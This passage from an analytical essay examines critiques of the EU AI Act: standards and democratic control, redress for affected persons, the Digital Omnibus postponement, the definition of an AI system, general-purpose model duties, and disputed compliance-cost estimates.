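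Outsiders could not easily influence the standards either. Consumer groups lack the money and staff for years of technical meetings, most people AI affects have no representation there, and the Parliament has no binding veto over a standard. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also see a constitutional risk. Since 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has limited the delegation of discretionary public powers to outside bodies. If the court came to treat standards as rules of law, it might find that the Commission had delegated too much power.

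Ebers and others shared the concern about democratic and judicial control. According to Madiega, they wanted the law itself to set binding requirements, such as which forms of algorithmic discrimination are prohibited, and to leave only the technical detail to standards. This version of the objection is more useful to a legislator because the Parliament could have drafted it as an amendment.

The Commission argued that relying on standards was flexible because providers could meet the requirements by other means, standards could keep up with the technology, and the Commission could write common specifications where standards were missing or inadequate. A parliament could hardly update testing methods every year, which is a reason to leave the methods to engineers, but it does not explain why engineers should also decide how much discrimination is tolerable.

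The Act largely kept the Commission's model and sets no numerical limits on bias. In 2024 the Court of Justice resolved one complaint, that harmonised standards often cost a few hundred euros each. It ruled that these standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in free access to the ones at issue outweighed the standards bodies' copyright.

### Complaints and lawsuits

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that an applicant whom the recruitment software wrongly rejected would have had no rights under the proposal. The applicant could not lodge a formal complaint with a market surveillance authority, take it to court for failing to act, or sue the provider or user for breaking the new rules. Consumer groups would have had no right to complain on people's behalf either. Only companies and others with duties under the law could challenge an authority's decisions, so authorities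 would face pressure only from those they regulate. They compare this with data protection, where individual complaints have led to important judgments against reluctant regulators, but enforcement is still weak.

Ebers and others made the same criticism. Smuha and others proposed an explicit right of redress and wanted citizens to have a say when the Commission amended the list of high-risk uses.

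Madiega reports all this but misstates one point. He writes that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found no mechanism for complaint or redress available to "AI systems users". Under the proposal, the user here is the employer. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius object that "affected communities", meaning people like the applicant, have no such mechanism.

According to the memorandum, documentation and strong controls would make redress possible under existing law. An equality body, for example, could demand the provider's documents and ask for tests of the software. This would help once someone had started a case, but the applicant might never learn that the employer had used AI, and would have no right to see the documents.

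The critics got more on this objection than on the other two. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, shows that the law now lists "affected persons" among those to whom it applies. Employers that use listed high-risk systems to help make decisions about people must tell those people. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a market surveillance authority. If a decision had legal or similarly significant effects on people and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions.

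The authority must take a complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the applicant to a decision on it or to compensation. An applicant seeking compensation would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law, and could use the explanation as evidence.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days before the first date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for most AI in products. The right to an explanation depends on a system being high-risk, so it will presumably have little effect before then.

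The law was postponed mainly because the standards were late, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius might have predicted. According to Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, the late standards, together with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment, made the burden on companies heavier than expected. If standards were as optional as the Commission had suggested in 2021, their absence would not have been a strong reason to postpone the law.

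In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the rules start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Parliament and the Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Companies can now plan, and delays in writing the standards can no longer postpone the rules without another amendment. However, the rules may start before the standards are ready.

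In 2021, the Commission expected the first standards in 2024 or 2025. In 2023 it formally asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. That month the two organisations also adopted emergency measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would complete the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the final formal vote if it passed the public enquiry. This makes the timetable more realistic but gives outsiders even less chance to influence the text. In July 2026 the legislators still described the standards as delayed. A finished standard gives a presumption of compliance only after the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal.

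If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the recruitment software company can still assess itself, but it will not be presumed to comply. Without the standards, the face identification company will need an outside assessor, which is the independent check Madiega thought the proposal guaranteed.

Older systems may escape both. Cuatrecasas notes that a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives companies a reason to release systems before December 2027, although few software companies can leave a product unchanged for long. The 2021 proposal contained a similar exemption.

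## Was the definition of AI too broad, and what would the rules cost?

The bans, requirements and fines in the proposal all concern "AI systems", so a company would first have to work out whether its product was one. Business groups thought the definition covered far too much ordinary software, while some academics thought it would miss some harmful software. The definition also affected cost estimates, because a wider one would put more companies under the rules.

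### What counted as AI in the proposal

Article 3(1) covers software that works towards objectives set by humans and produces outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. Developers must also have used at least one technique from Annex I, which has three families:

- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have written down
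- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

The Commission could add techniques by delegated act. Madiega reports all this accurately, and notes that the definition largely follows the OECD's. The European Commission acknowledges in the memorandum to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) that most respondents to its consultation wanted a narrow, clear and precise definition.

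Almost all software pursues human objectives and produces some output, so in practice whether a program counts as AI depends on the list of techniques in Annex I. Suppose a college uses a computer to rank applicants. A neural network trained on the records of past students is an AI system because it uses machine learning. A spreadsheet that starts from the share of past students who passed and adjusts it for each applicant's grades is probably one too, since the list includes Bayesian estimation. A program that only sorts applicants by exam mark is harder to classify, because sorting is not on the list but a lawyer could call it a logic-based approach.

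### Too broad or too narrow?

The Big Data Value Association (BDVA/DAIRO, 2021) thought the definition of AI might cover even a sorting routine. Its feedback on the proposal warned that the Commission risked writing rules for "high-risk software systems" in general. SBS (2021), which represents small firms in standard-setting, pointed out that insurers and credit rating companies had used statistical models for decades without specific regulation. DOT Europe (2021), an association of online companies, wanted to exclude purely statistical systems.

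Ebers and others also found the definition too broad and asked for exemptions for research and open-source software. AmCham EU wanted it to cover only high-risk applications. But the proposal already had a separate step, using Annex III, for deciding which AI was high-risk, so AmCham's definition would have repeated that step.

Smuha and others worried instead that the definition was too narrow. They wanted the law to cover every computational system used in the high-risk areas, whether or not anyone called it AI. Their argument is persuasive in the college's case, since an applicant who loses a place through a faulty sorting routine is no better off than one rejected by a neural network. AlgorithmWatch preferred the term "automated and algorithmic decision-making" systems, which would draw attention to the effect on people. That term suits the college's three programs but describes deepfake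 software poorly.

One reply to the business groups is that the proposal attaches new duties only to listed uses. An online shop that sorts shoes by price might technically have an AI system, but it would have no new duties because sorting shoes is not on the list. A broad definition would therefore cost most companies little.

Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, reject this reply. They imagine a school that uses a small Excel macro to check whether an applicant's postcode is in its catchment area. The macro is logic-based and helps determine access to education, so the school would have to meet the full high-risk requirements. They add that even companies outside the high-risk areas would need to follow the law in case the Commission extended the list.

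The school example is a good one because, although the documentation for such a macro might fit on a page, a quality management system for it would be absurd. Some of their other examples are much weaker. They claim that a search tool for a bank's call centre would be high-risk because it relates to financial services, but Annex III lists the scoring of loan applicants, not everything a bank does. The broad definition is therefore a problem mainly within the listed uses.

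One proposed solution is to limit the rules to machine learning that people cannot interpret. The rules would then not apply to a formula that marked down applicants from poor districts, even though everyone could see how it worked.

### The definition in the Act

Within days of the briefing's publication, the Council presidency narrowed the definition because it wanted to exclude traditional software. Its compromise text of 29 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), kept the list of techniques but also required a system to be able to work out how to achieve its objectives "by learning, reasoning or modelling".

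The Act drops the list. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may or may not adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The word "machine-based" addresses another complaint in the briefing, that a definition limited to "software" might miss future technology. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

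The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 give examples of what falls outside the definition, including sorting or filtering a database, ordinary spreadsheets, and forecasts that simply use a past average. The college's neural network is still an AI system, but its sorting routine is not. The Bayesian spreadsheet is probably excluded too, if staff chose its formula and numbers.

The guidelines also appear to exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods. Lenders have long used logistic regression to score loan applicants. If the courts accept this exclusion, a bank might avoid the high-risk rules by choosing an older method, even though the applicant faces the same decision. Smuha and others feared something very close to this. Ebers and others got an exemption for research and a partial one for open-source systems, though the open-source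 exemption does not cover high-risk uses.

### Who is responsible for a general-purpose model?

The group that Madiega calls the European Enterprises Alliance complained that it was unclear who was responsible for what when several companies contributed to one AI system. It was especially concerned about companies that offer open-source models or general-purpose application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software use a model. Such a company might not intend its model for any high-risk use, but a customer could still use it that way.

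A start-up might rent a language model through an API and use it to build a tool for ranking job applicants. Under the proposal, the start-up would be the provider, so it would have to examine the training data for bias and document how the system was developed. But only the model's maker would know what the training data were, and it would have no clear duty to tell the start-up. If the model was open-source, there might be no company to ask. BDVA/DAIRO raised the related question of whether pre-trained components would need their own certification.

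Madiega discusses this problem in two sentences of the paragraph on the risk-based approach. They are the closest the first edition, published a year before ChatGPT was released, comes to discussing general-purpose AI.

The presidency's text of 29 November exempted the model's maker. Under a new Article 52a, a general-purpose system had no "intended purpose", and selling it triggered none of the law's requirements. The rule was clear, but it left the start-up with all the duties and still without information.

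Small technology companies objected to this kind of exemption. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* says that "Big Tech" wanted general-purpose AI out of the law, and calls for companies along the value chain to share duties. The alliance's members often cannot afford to train large models, so they depend on the few companies that can.

By the second edition in June 2023, the Council and the Parliament had both moved away from a full exemption for general-purpose systems. The Council wanted the Commission to adapt the high-risk requirements to these systems. The Parliament wanted direct duties for the makers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many tasks. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that the Parliament's rules would add between 0.07% and 1.34% to the cost of building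 such a model.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The maker must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs to this group. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the code of practice that the Commission published to help companies comply until technical standards are ready.

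Anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes its provider, so the start-up is still responsible for its ranking tool. But the model's maker now has to help by supplying documentation, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk.

The exemption has left part of the 2021 problem unsolved. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports that developers of high-risk systems have trouble getting the information they need to comply, particularly when they use open-source models. The brief accompanies a study of the same name, which draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common the difficulty is, but it is what one would expect from the exemption.

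### The €31 billion estimate

The briefing cites the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (Mueller, July 2021), which predicted that the annual cost would reach €10.9 billion by 2025 and that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. Madiega adds that experts at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and "other economists" dispute such estimates, but doesn't say why.

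The briefing also leaves out that CEPS helped write the study from which the Center took its main figure. The Commission had ordered the study to support its impact assessment. The study estimated that a company that did not yet meet any of the requirements would face compliance costs of 17% of the investment in an AI system.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains the mistake in the Center's €31 billion estimate. The Center apparently multiplied the 17% by a high estimate of all AI investment in Europe between 2021 and 2025, which would put that investment at about €182 billion. But the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total and the Commission put at 5% to 15%. At 10%, the cost falls to about €3.1 billion over five years. It falls further if companies already do some of what the law requires, such as testing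 their software for accuracy.

CEPS was defending its own work, but the correction is right. The misreading was easy to make. DataGuidance, a legal information service, announced the study with a headline that put compliance at 17% of "total AI investment costs".

Mueller defended the estimate in Tech Monitor, arguing that the 10% was arbitrary and that sectors making up as much as 35% of the European economy were exposed. He has some grounds for calling the 10% arbitrary, since the true share is unknown and depends on how the law defines high risk, according to a passage from the supporting study that Barczentewicz and Mueller quote. The 35% is much too high because it counts whole sectors instead of the listed uses within them. Even if 35% of AI spending were subject to the 17%, the result would be about €11 billion, not €31 billion.

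Mueller also asked why the law was necessary if companies already did much of what it required. The Commission replied that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' good will. That is a fair answer, but the more companies that comply only because the law requires it, the less of the cost the Commission can treat as spending they would have made anyway.

The "other economists" are probably Meeri Haataja and Joanna Bryson, who discussed the estimate in August 2021 in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, though neither is an economist. *Reflections on the EU's AI Act* (2022) lists Haataja as chief executive of the company Saidot and Bryson as a professor of ethics and technology. In the 2021 paper, they observe that the Center confused the Commission's impact assessment with the supporting study, two documents that sometimes treat costs differently. They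 also set aside the effect on the whole economy, which is what the €31 billion figure estimates.

Madiega's description of the Center as "representing large online platforms" is also imprecise, because the Center does not formally represent platforms as a trade association would. "Industry-funded" would have been accurate, since the Center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that calls itself nonpartisan and has received money from large technology companies. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with 'warnings'* (2021) tells readers to look at who sits on its board.

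### What one system would cost

The figures in section 3.3 of the memorandum are for an average high-risk system costing €170,000. The cost in the last row of the table comes from the supporting study because the Commission left it out.

| Cost | Who pays | Amount | Share of €170,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | Provider | €6,000–7,000 | About 4% |
| Verification | Provider | €3,000–7,500 | 2–4% |
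| Human oversight | Each user, every year | €5,000–8,000 | 3–5% |
| New quality management system | Provider without one | €193,000–330,050, then €71,400 a year | 114–194%, then 42% a year |

By the European Commission's figures, the provider would pay €9,000 to €14,500, or 5% to 9% of the cost of the system. This is much less than the study's 17%, partly because the Commission counted human oversight as a cost to users and assumed that companies would pay for accuracy and robustness anyway. Together, users could easily pay more than the provider. If 50 employers bought the same recruitment software, they would spend a total of €250,000 to €400,000 a year on oversight.

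The largest cost is the quality management system. Mueller's figure of up to €400,000 for a small business seems to be the top of the range plus one year's maintenance. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff call it "misleading" to include this cost, since most companies that make AI systems already have a quality management system. An official told Tech Monitor that the €400,000 came from an expert on medical devices who was thinking of a company with 100 employees, but Mueller applied it to companies with up to 50.

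The Center has the better argument here. The official explained that most of the companies concerned were already subject to product safety law. That is true of medical device makers but not of recruitment software start-ups, which may well have to build their first quality management systems because of this law. Barczentewicz and Mueller argue more generally that the Commission counted the costs to existing companies and overlooked companies that did not exist yet.

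### Small firms and the later evidence

Besides sandboxes, the European Digital SME Alliance asked for less stringent conformity requirements and a real role for small firms in writing standards. The Act gives small firms simpler technical documentation, lower assessment fees and lower maximum fines, and it simplifies parts of the quality management requirement for the smallest. The law can less easily guarantee them a role in writing standards, because small firms, like consumer groups, can rarely spare the staff to take part.

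In *A New Study Lays Bare the Cost of the GDPR*, Mueller later cited research by three Oxford economists as evidence that small firms suffer most. The economists found that the GDPR had cut profits by an average of 12.5% at small IT companies, but by only 4.6% at large ones. This is a good reason to worry about who would bear the cost of the AI rules, but it is weaker evidence of how large that cost would be, since nearly every company handles personal data and far fewer make high-risk AI.

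The 2021 numbers were still in use during the negotiations over the Digital Omnibus. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) wrote *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* as head of DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association that wanted looser rules for machinery and medical devices. The article puts the initial cost for a company with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000. The lower figure comes from the 2021 supporting study. For the upper figure, the article cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association, and seems to count €300,000 of annual running costs as initial costs.

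The article also repeats the figure of a 20% fall in investment. But DIGITALEUROPE itself estimates that complying with the Act would cost €3.3 billion a year. At that rate, the total would take more than nine years to reach the €31 billion in the headline.

Bonefeld-Dahl's most useful evidence is a single case. A manufacturer's machines kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers, so it developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people. It dropped the project after looking at the Act's requirements. The company probably lost something useful, but if the camera mistook a person for an animal, the machine could keep running and injure them. Because the high-risk requirements do not apply yet, nobody has been able to measure what companies spend on meeting them.
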